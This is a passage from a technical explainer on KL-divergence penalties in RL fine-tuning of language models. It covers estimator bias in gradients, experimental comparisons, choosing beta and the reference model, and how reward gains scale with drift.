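$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k_3]=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Using k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL, although k3's value estimates the reverse KL. The full gradient is that of the reverse KL, so using k3 in the reward gives the remainder, which is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

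The two-token example shows how much the options differ. The trained policy gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The table lists the gradient of the penalty, at beta = 1, with respect to the first token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability). A positive value makes the optimiser lower that logit, which moves the policy towards the reference.

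| estimator and placement | if the policy draws the first token | if it draws the second | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.139 | 0.879 | 0.287 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.139 | 0.879 | 0.287 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 1.600 | 0.400 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.039 | −0.721 | −0.113 |

The true value is 0.287. With k3 in the reward the sign is wrong, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference.

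The k2 row matches the k1-in-reward row on every draw because differentiating half the squared log ratio gives the log ratio times ∇log π(y). So although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, its gradient is unbiased. Tang and Munos prove this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), as do Liu and colleagues. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for whole answers because k3 contains the probability ratio, which grows exponentially with the log ratio and can destabilise training.

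Computing the KL over the full vocabulary also avoids the problem at a single position. The software then averages over every possible next token, and differentiating that sum gives 0.287 without sampling. The top-k method of Zhang and Ba still samples one token from the tail, so they add a correction term that equals zero and serves only to keep the gradient unbiased.

### The effect of a token on later drift

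These results treat the output as a single choice. In an answer of many tokens, an early token also affects the drift at later positions.

Suppose both models give A and B equal probability as the first token. After A, the next-token distributions are the ones in the two-token example, with a KL of 0.335 nats. After B, the two models' distributions are identical. Making A less likely therefore reduces the policy's expected drift, and the gradient of that drift with respect to A's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.335 = 0.084. A loss that differentiates each token's KL separately gives a gradient of zero for that logit, because the models' first-token distributions are identical.

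Tang and Munos therefore call token-level losses a partial gradient at best. The full gradient weights each token by the drift from that token onwards:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_s|x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s|x,y_{<s})}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Putting k1 in the reward produces this automatically if the software credits each token with later rewards, as PPO does. Squaring the summed log ratio of a whole answer also works. Squaring each token's log ratio and then adding the results doesn't, because that again treats every position separately. The mismatch is worse for k3 in the loss. It pulls the policy towards the reference in the forward direction at each prefix, but the prefixes come from the trained policy. Tang and Munos point out that the result is not the gradient of any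 standard divergence between whole answers.

### Four configurations on MATH

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set, with beta set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each problem, they sampled five answers of up to 1,024 tokens, always from the current policy, and they used the initial model as the reference.

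Training was stable with k1 in the reward. With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every beta except 0.1, and Qwen became unstable at beta = 1. (The paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for Qwen at 0.1.) The runs that stayed stable performed much like runs with no penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that added noise destabilised the other runs. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every beta. With k3 in the loss, training was stable despite the bias.

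Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward performed better. For Qwen at beta = 0.05, it scored 6.21% higher than k3 in the loss on two mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% on the science questions. These percentages are relative, so a gain of 6.21% would lift an accuracy of 40% to about 42.5%. The reason the pattern differs between the models is unclear. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower and that k1 in the reward led to lower entropy, but they acknowledge that neither observation explains the gap in performance.

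A smaller experiment isolates the bias better. Adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss restores both terms of the gradient. In the two-token example, k3 then gives −0.113 + 0.400 = 0.287. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at beta = 0.1. Using k3 in the loss alone performed worse than using k1 in the reward, and worse than using either estimator in both places. The two k3 setups differed only in whether the gradient included the missing term. The experiment covers one model and one short run length, but it suggests that the bias itself reduces performance somewhat.

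We can't conclude from these results that a penalty is worthwhile. Larger values of beta lowered scores in the MATH experiments. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did best.

Their asynchronous runs gave a different result. In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates answers while another updates the weights, so the answers come from a policy several updates old. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, at delays of 5, 10 and 20, with beta at 0.005. Runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stayed stable, while runs with no penalty, k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward were unstable. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at a delay of 10, and k1 in the reward again finished ahead of k3 in the loss on every evaluation. A weak penalty can therefore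 help keep delayed training stable even where it brings no benefit with fresh samples.

### Why a biased gradient can train stably

At any given prefix, k3 in the loss pulls the policy towards the reference, because the forward KL is zero only when the two distributions match. The bias changes the strength of the pull and the point where it balances the reward. This effect is small when the policies are close, because forward and reverse KL then have the same quadratic approximation and nearly the same gradients.

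Tang and Munos saw this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH at beta = 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar curves of reward against drift, while k1 in the loss drifted most for a given reward. When they instead trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model, starting from a large KL, a correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL over whole answers, but k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Including the effect on later tokens in the gradient reduced the KL even faster. They speculate that long reinforcement learning runs, which move far from the reference, might also show this difference, but they did not test this.

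The same reasoning explains the collapse with k3 in the reward. Near the reference, the reverse-KL and forward-KL gradients almost cancel, so the penalty barely restrains the policy. Further away, their difference can push the policy even further from the reference, as it does in the two-token example.

The methods differ greatly in how strongly they pull the policy back when it is far from the reference. Liu and colleagues compare the factor that multiplies ∇log π(y) in each method, which is the log ratio for k1 in the reward and 1 − r for k3 in the loss. If the trained policy makes a token 100 times as probable as the reference does, the factors are 4.6 and 0.99. If it makes the token 100 times less probable, they are −4.6 and −99. So k3 in the loss only weakly discourages text that the reference would almost never produce, and it produces a very large update when the policy happens to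 sample a token it has almost stopped producing.

Stable training can also settle on the wrong policy. Under a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is no longer the tilted distribution but

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where r(y) is the reward and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In a test with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos found that k3 in the loss converged to this policy. The earlier example with answers A to D, where only A is wrong, shows how much the choice can matter. Treat each answer as a single token. At beta = 1, the reverse-KL optimum gives A a probability of 0.269 and the forward-KL optimum gives it 0.293. At beta = 0.1, the figures are 0.00005 and 0.048. The forward penalty becomes infinite as A disappears, so the policy goes on giving the wrong answer almost 5% of the time.

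### Correcting for stale samples

Software that reuses a batch for several updates has the same problem as asynchronous training, on a smaller scale. As with measurements, the remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's term by w, the ratio of the sample's current probability to its probability when it was generated. PPO already applies such a weight to the reward, so a penalty inside the reward is weighted too. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO applies no weight to its separate KL term, and proposes using w times k3 there.

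This repairs more than the staleness. The weight itself depends on the current policy, so it contributes to the gradient:

$$\nabla(w\,k_3)=w\,(k_3+1-r)\,\nabla\log\pi=w\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

Differentiating w supplies the score-function term that is missing when unweighted k3 is used as a loss. Weighted k3 therefore gives the reverse-KL gradient at each prefix, even on the first update after sampling, when every weight equals one. Treating w as a constant to simplify the code removes this term and gives the forward-KL gradient again.

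DeepSeek used the weighted formula in the training run that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. The paper reports that plain k3 gave unbounded weights to tokens that the current policy had made much less probable than the reference, which made updates noisy and degraded the samples over time. It credits the weighted version with helping training converge stably, but includes no experiment that isolates its effect. DeepSeek also left the reward term out of the update for some stale answers, namely those that scored below their group's average and for which the average log ratio between the old and current policies exceeded a threshold. The old policy's probabilities came from the text-generating program, so the threshold also covered numerical mismatch between that program and the training program.

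Zhang and colleagues tested their corrected objectives on Qwen3-4B. After 400 steps, their reverse-KL method with clipped weights scored 50.7% on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, compared with 33.5% for GRPO and 44.7% for DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the penalty. The method also differed from GRPO in its clipping, prompt selection and regular updates of the reference, so the 17-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the KL correction. A forward-KL version scored slightly lower on AIME 2025 and slightly higher on AIME 2024.

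Weighting each token separately does not correct for the prefixes, which still come from the older policy. Correcting for them requires multiplying the weights of all the tokens in the answer. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable, the product is about 21,000. Shah and colleagues note that the variance of this product is why practical systems use token-level weights and accept some bias.

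Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that a penalty in the reward can make the product unnecessary for keeping the best policy unchanged once training has reached it. For a broad family of updates, there are two ways to do this. One is to use whole-answer weights, and the other is to put a KL penalty inside the reward with a suitable baseline, such as the group's average penalised reward. The second works because every answer has the same penalised reward at the optimum. In the example with answers A to D at beta = 1, A scores 0 − ln(0.269/0.500) = 0.620, and B scores 1 − ln(0.439/0.300), which is also 0.620. Subtracting the group average leaves zero for each answer, whichever policy wrote it, so stale samples don't change the policy. *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) uses the related property of k2 to define one loss for fresh and stale samples.

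The theorem describes the end point and does not guarantee a correct gradient along the way. Cao and colleagues' learning guarantee also requires the stale data to cover the answers that any candidate policy might give, though shifting the baseline by a constant relaxes this requirement. Their result may help explain why k1 in the reward kept working despite long delays in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but those runs probably stopped far from the optimum.

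### Bug or design choice

Researchers still disagree about using k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos call it a bug. The restraint comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the value of the estimate unbiased but scales the restraint by the same constant. Setting the constant to zero therefore removes the restraint, which a developer who thinks of the term as optional would not expect. Zhang and colleagues treat forward and reverse KL as alternative designs, provided that the gradient matches the objective the developer chose. Their benchmark results are mixed and give neither direction a clear advantage.

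When beta is tiny and the policy drifts little, the evidence suggests that using k3 in the loss does little harm. DeepSeek's researchers found that training on mathematics sometimes worked better with a very weak penalty or none, where the choice of estimator matters even less. The case for an unbiased gradient is stronger when beta is meant to hold the policy at a particular distance from the base model, because the forward and reverse penalties balance reward against drift differently at the same beta. The experiments comparing the two penalties used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and fairly short answers, so the size of the effect in frontier-scale runs is still unknown.

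### A check for a codebase

An engineer can find out which gradient a codebase computes by running its real loss function on the two-token example.

1. Set the trained probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the reference probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the task reward to zero and beta to 1. Switch off baselines, reward scaling, length normalisation and clipping.
2. Pass in each token once as the sampled token, and average the two gradients on the first logit with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A result of 0.287 is correct. The other averages in the table identify the fault: 0 for k1 in the loss, 0.400 for k3 in the loss and −0.113 for k3 in the reward.
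3. To test stale samples, give the older policy probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and use those as the averaging weights. The result should still be 0.287. Plain k3 in the loss gives 1.00, weighted k3 with w held constant gives 0.400, and k1 in the reward without a weight gives 0.583.
4. Return to fresh samples and run the two-step example, in which only the first token A leads to drift. The gradient on A's logit at the first position should be 0.084. A result of zero means that the software ignores the effect of a token on later drift.

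## Choosing the penalty's strength and the reference model

A developer who has implemented the gradient correctly still has to choose the penalty's strength and the reference model. The simplest approach is to keep both constant for the whole run.

### A fixed coefficient

*ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer reviewers, used the frozen model from its first training stage as the reference and set beta to 0.1 to balance reward against stable generation. According to Lambert, the open-source training library open-instruct uses a constant beta of 0.05.

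A frozen reference model takes up memory and has to process every sampled answer. At 16 bits per weight, a reference with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 GB. Scoring an answer with the reference takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on that answer, though generating the answers often takes longer than either. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids storing a second copy of the model because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, which can be switched off to recover the reference.

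For a yes-or-no reward, the tilted distribution puts an upper limit on beta. If the base policy succeeds with probability p and the optimum should succeed with probability s, then

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{1/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\ln\frac{s}{1-s}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

For the optimal policy to solve a prompt 99% of the time when the base policy solves it half the time, beta can be at most 0.218. If the base policy solves the prompt one time in a hundred, the limit is 0.109. At beta = 0.5, the optimal policy would solve that harder prompt only 7% of the time.

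The effect of a fixed beta depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs, which kept that effect consistent when they retrained the reward model during a run. If beta is too large, drift stays near zero and the reward hardly rises. If it is too small, drift keeps growing, and with a learned reward the text may get worse while its score improves.

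### Steering beta towards a target

Fixing beta does not fix the drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target drift and let a controller adjust beta:

$$e=\min\big(0.2,\ \max(-0.2,\ d-1)\big),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\Big(1+\frac{e}{10}\Big)\,\beta_{\text{old}}.$$

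Here d is the measured drift divided by the target, so d − 1 is the relative error, and e is that error clipped to the range −0.2 to 0.2.

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured drift is 9 nats and beta is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so beta rises by 2% to 0.102. If the drift were 5.4 nats, the error would be −0.1 and beta would fall by 1% to 0.099.

The clip prevents one noisy measurement from changing beta by more than 2%, but it also makes the controller slow, so doubling beta takes 35 updates. Every run starts with no drift, so beta falls by 2% at each update until the drift reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, beta drops to 13% of its starting value, and the drift may overshoot the target while the controller raises beta again.

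The controller adds almost no computation, because the software already computes the KL for the penalty, but the developer needs to know how much drift is appropriate. If the target KL is too low, beta keeps rising and the reward levels off early. If the target is higher than the drift the policy would reach without a penalty, beta shrinks towards zero and the run has practically no penalty.

A KL target set for the whole answer becomes stricter per token as answers grow longer. A target of 8 nats allows an average of 0.008 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, but only 0.002 over 4,000.

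Adaptive controllers have since become less common. Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, removed its controller in a rewrite, and that most developers have returned to a small constant beta or no penalty.

### A drift budget

With a budget, training maximises the expected reward subject to KL ≤ δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the best policy under this constraint is again a tilted distribution, with the constraint's Lagrange multiplier in the role of beta. A budget and a penalty therefore select from the same family of policies. In the example with answers A to D, a budget of 0.111 nats gives the same optimum as beta = 1, and a budget of 0.328 nats gives the same optimum as beta = 0.5. A budget above 0.693 nats does not limit the reward, because that much drift is enough for full reward.

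Software can enforce a budget by raising beta when the measured drift exceeds δ and lowering it, as far as zero, when the drift is below δ. *ARES* (2025), a method for training models that reason about text and images, does this with a moving average of the KL. The drift can still exceed the budget until beta has risen enough to reduce it. Stopping the run when the drift reaches δ is cruder but doesn't require beta.

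ARES uses the budget to limit how long the model reasons. The argument rests on a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity f and any t > 0:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\le\frac{1}{t}\Big(\delta+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{tf}\big]\Big).$$

Suppose the reference's answer lengths roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 300. With the best choice of t, the average length is then at most 1,000 + 300√(2δ) tokens, which is 1,600 for a budget of 2 nats and 2,200 for 8 nats.

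It also matters whether the budget applies to the average over prompts or to each prompt separately. In the earlier mixture, where the base policy solves half the prompts with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.01, an average of 2.65 nats is enough for perfect reliability. A separate budget of 2.65 nats for each prompt would limit success on the hard prompts to about 71%, while the easy prompts would need only about a quarter of theirs.

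### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference increasingly restrains the policy when a long run has to move it far from the base model. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a run in which the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored averages. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already reason at length, and trained it on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, with beta set to 0.0001.

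The researchers usually reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving, sometimes after a sudden rise in KL. When they extended the first stage without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores kept improving. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as new training data and a penalty for answers that failed to end properly. Each reset also cleared the optimiser, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of moving the reference.

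Resetting the reference model has the same effect on the optimum as reducing beta. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is the tilted distribution for the original reference with coefficient beta/i, because each round applies the reward tilt again. The table shows this for the four-answer example with beta = 2.

| round | expected reward | drift from the latest reference (nats) | drift from the base policy (nats) |
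|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.026 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.015 | 0.328 |

The KL that the penalty uses falls from round to round while drift from the base policy grows tenfold.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this equivalence with a learned reward. One run reset the reference, and another kept the original reference but divided beta by i in round i. The declining beta clearly outperformed a constant one but did not match the resets. The researchers attribute this gap to resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model proved accurate in the previous round, which a weaker pull towards the original model does not ensure. More steps between resets gave a better trade-off between drift and a more trusted measure of quality.

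Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer a different argument for resets. They measure a policy's coverage by the average number of samples needed to draw one optimal answer, and show that coverage can collapse even as the expected reward rises. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.2, a second answer has reward 0.95 and probability 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 is spread thinly over many worthless answers. Gradient ascent raises the second answer's logit about twice as fast as the best answer's, because the policy samples the second answer more often. The expected reward rises as the worthless answers lose probability, but the best answer loses probability too.

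Huang and colleagues construct a case where the base policy needs at most six samples to find an optimal answer. Before training gets within ε of the best reward, it passes through policies that need a number of samples exponential in 1/√ε to find one. This happens even with exact gradients, however strong the KL penalty towards the base model. A penalty weak enough to allow large improvements has a significant effect only after the policy has almost stopped producing the best answer. Resetting the reference model between rounds allows a penalty strong enough to keep coverage from collapsing in each round, while the policy can still move far from the base model over many rounds.

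Their convergence guarantees cover policies that are linear in fixed features, a large simplification of a real network.

Resets need no more memory than a fixed reference, but resetting makes sense only if the latest policy is worth staying close to. If that policy has already learned to exploit the reward, a reset makes the exploit part of the new reference. Total drift is almost unrestrained when resets are very frequent, while very rare resets let the penalty dominate the update and stall progress. A running average of past weights, as in Zhang and Ba's method, moves the reference gradually, so there is no reset time to choose.

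### Penalising part of the output

A uniform penalty charges the same price for drift at every token, including the few where the base model most needs to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weight each token's log ratio by the base model's certainty at that position:

$$c^{\kappa},\qquad c=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},$$

where H is the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, H<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible entropy and the exponent κ sets how sharply the penalty falls with uncertainty.

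Researchers trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Most errors came from a few critical tokens, where the model treated the longer number as if it had a familiar length. The model's certainty was 0.13 lower on average at these tokens than elsewhere. Their method multiplies the penalty at each token by the model's certainty raised to the power κ. If certainty elsewhere is close to 1, this reduces the penalty at a critical token by only 13% when κ = 1, but by 75% when κ = 10.

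The weighted penalty led to clearly higher accuracy than the standard one over a wide range of exponents. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens repeatedly slipped back towards its original value. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their model and task are very small and that the method does not address overconfidence. If the base model is certain and wrong, the penalty is strongest on the tokens that most need to change. The weighting adds little computation or memory, since the software can compute the entropy while scoring the answer and keep one number per token.

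*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CoKL, which selects whole answers by correctness. It conditions both models on giving a correct answer and penalises the forward KL between the resulting distributions. If Z is the current policy's success rate and π⁺<sub>ref</sub> is the reference conditioned on being correct, the penalty equals

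$$\text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{+}_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y)\big]+\log Z.$$

The middle term is ordinary supervised training on the reference's correct answers. The last term cancels the part of that training that would just raise the success rate, so the penalty depends only on the relative proportions of the correct answers. In the four-answer example, the penalty is zero whenever B, C and D keep their original proportions of 6:3:1, whether the policy gives A half the time or never. A policy that always answers B receives an infinite penalty.

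CoKL requires a reliable checker and a stock of correct answers from the reference model. A developer can sample these answers before training, so the reference model does not have to stay in memory. CoKL gives no protection on prompts that the reference model never solves in those samples.

### Dropping the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) gives the usual argument for removing the penalty from reasoning training. In RLHF, the developer wants to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the starting model, but training a model to reason at length can change its outputs a great deal, so the restriction is unnecessary. DAPO's reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models on very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the penalty.

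Limited memory can also rule out the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for science and mathematics problems without it because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of the two H100 processors used.

The argument is weaker when the reward is learned, because a learned reward can be badly wrong on unfamiliar text, as in Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalised runs. A checker applies the same rule to unusual and familiar solutions. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that reasoning training without a penalty may also lead to incoherent or irrelevant output, but it does not measure this effect.

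Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs showed that stale samples are another reason to keep some restraint on the policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also supports keeping some restraint. In small models trained from scratch with a reward only at the end of each attempt, GRPO's error grew during training when beta was 0. The GRPO baseline therefore used beta = 0.04, with the penalty measured against the policy that had generated the samples. There was no base model to preserve, and the penalty instead kept the policy close to its own recent data.

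The third case is a strong starting model. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that arguments for dropping the penalty often concern base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, and that drift could do more harm to a model that already reasons coherently. Without any countermeasure, the entropy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output fell steeply early in training. A penalty with beta = 0.0001 slowed the fall, but so did DAPO's looser upper clipping limit and an adaptive entropy bonus. The researchers combined the penalty with the looser limit. These results support a weak penalty as one way to slow the loss of entropy, but they do not show that it is necessary.

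### When the base model is right, and when it is wrong

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a penalty can help in one experiment and hinder in another. It treats planning as finding a path through a graph. In Blocksworld, for example, each arrangement of toy blocks is a node, each legal move is an edge, and a plan is a path from one arrangement to another. The analysis assumes that the model chooses its next node based only on the current node and the destination.

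With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, they prove that training with a penalty settles where each next node k has either zero probability or

$$q(k)\propto q_{\mathrm{base}}(k)\,e^{p(k)/\beta}.$$

Here p(k) is the probability that the path is valid if the model moves to k. This is the same tilted distribution, applied to one move at a time.

If the base model gives a valid move a low probability, the penalty can keep that move from disappearing, but it also limits how large the move's probability can become. Suppose that only one move can succeed, that it always does, and that the base model gives it a probability of 0.001. Under the formula, its probability rises to 0.957 at beta = 0.1 but only to 0.007 at beta = 0.5. The penalty preserves useful alternatives when the base model is already capable, but it also preserves a weak base model's mistakes.

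Wang and colleagues tested this on a random graph of 100 nodes with a one-layer transformer. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the variety of correct paths kept falling until the model gave only one path per pair. As variety ran out, accuracy on new pairs began to fall. Stronger penalties preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy.

The model continues to lose variety even at perfect accuracy because the samples are random. If one of two equally good moves happens to appear more often in a batch, the update makes it more probable, and the next batch is then more likely to contain it. The penalty counters this by pulling the probabilities back towards the base model's. Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the value of each move, kept several valid moves in experiments where the reward also covered individual steps.

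Wang and colleagues credit a penalty with preserving rare good answers, while Huang and colleagues describe coverage collapsing despite a penalty. The two results concern different stages of training. Wang and colleagues describe the policy that training settles on, whereas Huang and colleagues show that training can pass through policies that almost never give the best answer before it settles. A run that stops early may therefore never benefit from the alternatives that the penalty would preserve at the end.

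### What limits drift without a penalty

Policies trained at beta = 0 still move gradually, partly because of clipping. PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability when the answer was sampled. With the limits in *Scaling Up RL*, a token in an above-average answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by 40%, and a token in a below-average answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

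Clipping limits how quickly the policy changes, but not how far it can move in total. A token whose probability grows by 40% in each of ten successive batches ends up about 29 times as probable as before. Clipping also doesn't restrain the first update after sampling, because every ratio is then one. Huang and colleagues conclude that clipping mainly helps by limiting the noise from large importance weights, and that it does not directly make optimisation easier.

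Small learning rates also slow drift. *Scaling Up RL* used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with the AdamW optimiser, which changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. At that rate, 1,000 updates in the same direction would change a weight by up to about 0.002. For a small step, halving the change in the weights cuts the resulting KL to about a quarter, though many small steps can still add up to a large drift.

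On-policy sampling also limits drift. The update reinforces only answers that the current policy samples, so it cannot directly teach an answer that the policy never produces. Lambert says this biases training towards solutions close to the starting model.

Recent recipes for agents that use tools put more effort into keeping the policy being trained close to the one that generated the samples. Lambert reports that training with TMax, a recipe for terminal agents, became more unstable when the model took more than ten turns and showed no instability when it took fewer than five. Long attempts leave more time for the sampling and training policies to diverge, especially in asynchronous systems.

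One answer is to remove unreliable tokens from the update. DPPO, a method that Lambert describes, selects them by the difference between a token's two probabilities instead of their ratio. A token that goes from 0.00001 to 0.0001 has a ratio of 10 but a difference of only 0.00009, while one that goes from 0.90 to 0.75 has a ratio of 0.83 but a difference of 0.15. A ratio limit of 20% would restrict the first, which hardly affects the output, and leave the second unrestricted.

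### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Developers of recent models have made quite different choices. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a single recipe that uses different penalty strengths for different subjects. The entries for GLM-5, Kimi and TMax are based on Lambert's account.

| recipe | penalty and reference | stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| *ReviewGuard* | beta = 0.1, frozen first-stage model | balances reward and stable generation |
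| *Scaling Up RL* | beta = 0.0001, reference reset periodically | stability and sustained entropy |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | strength varies by subject; weak or absent for mathematics | can improve performance |
| *DAPO* | none | long reasoning requires large changes |
| *UloRL* | none | follows DAPO |
| *Aryabhata 2* | none | not enough memory for a reference |
| GLM-5 | none | faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | none, and no reference policy | Lambert gives none |
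| TMax | none | a small penalty softened collapses but lowered reward |

The coefficients are not directly comparable, because the reward scales and estimators differ.

An entry of "none" may also conceal an implicit penalty. Huang and colleagues analyse a squared-error loss used to train Kimi models, which has the general form

$$\Big(r(y)-b-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{prev}}(y)}\Big)^2,$$

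where b is a baseline, such as the average reward, and π<sub>prev</sub> is the most recent policy. A perfect fit makes π(y) equal to π<sub>prev</sub>(y) multiplied by exp((r(y) − b)/β), which is a tilted distribution with the previous policy as its reference. Such a recipe has no penalty on drift from the base model, but it still restrains each round of training, much as a reference that resets every round would.

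## Reading reward gains against drift

With or without a penalty, a developer has to decide when further training is no longer worthwhile. The developer can't judge this from the proxy reward alone, because training raises that reward whether or not the answers improve. The developer also needs a gold reward that training never optimises, with both rewards plotted against drift.

1. Choose a few hundred prompts that training does not use, and choose a gold reward. Human ratings are the most direct option. A larger reward model fitted to separate data costs less, and a stricter set of tests can serve when the proxy is itself a checker.
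2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the base policy and score them with both rewards. For each reward, record the mean and the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt.
3. Save checkpoints at regular intervals. For each one, compute both rewards and the drift from the base policy in nats per answer, with the same prompts and sampling settings throughout.
4. Express each reward as a gain over the base policy in standard deviations, and plot both gains against the square root of the drift.

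Plotting reward against the square root of KL spreads the checkpoints evenly along the axis, because KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps without a KL penalty, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The square root also turns the theoretical limit on reward gains into a straight line.

### The square-root law

In RLHF experiments, reward often rises roughly in proportion to the square root of drift, measured as KL divergence from the base policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported this pattern and linked it to the fact that a small change from the base policy alters the expected reward in proportion to its size, but the KL in proportion to its square. The paper also includes a guess that this square-root relationship might be an upper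 bound on reward at a given KL.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves such a bound for rewards with Gaussian-like tails. The proof uses the same inequality that limits answer length under a drift budget. Let μ be the base policy's mean reward and K the drift. For any t > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\le\frac{1}{t}\Big(K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big]\Big).$$

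Rewards have Gaussian-like tails, with constant σ, if the logarithm on the right is never more than t²σ²/2, its value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain is then at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The upper bound on the gain therefore doubles when the drift quadruples, from 2σ at 2 nats to 4σ at 8 nats.

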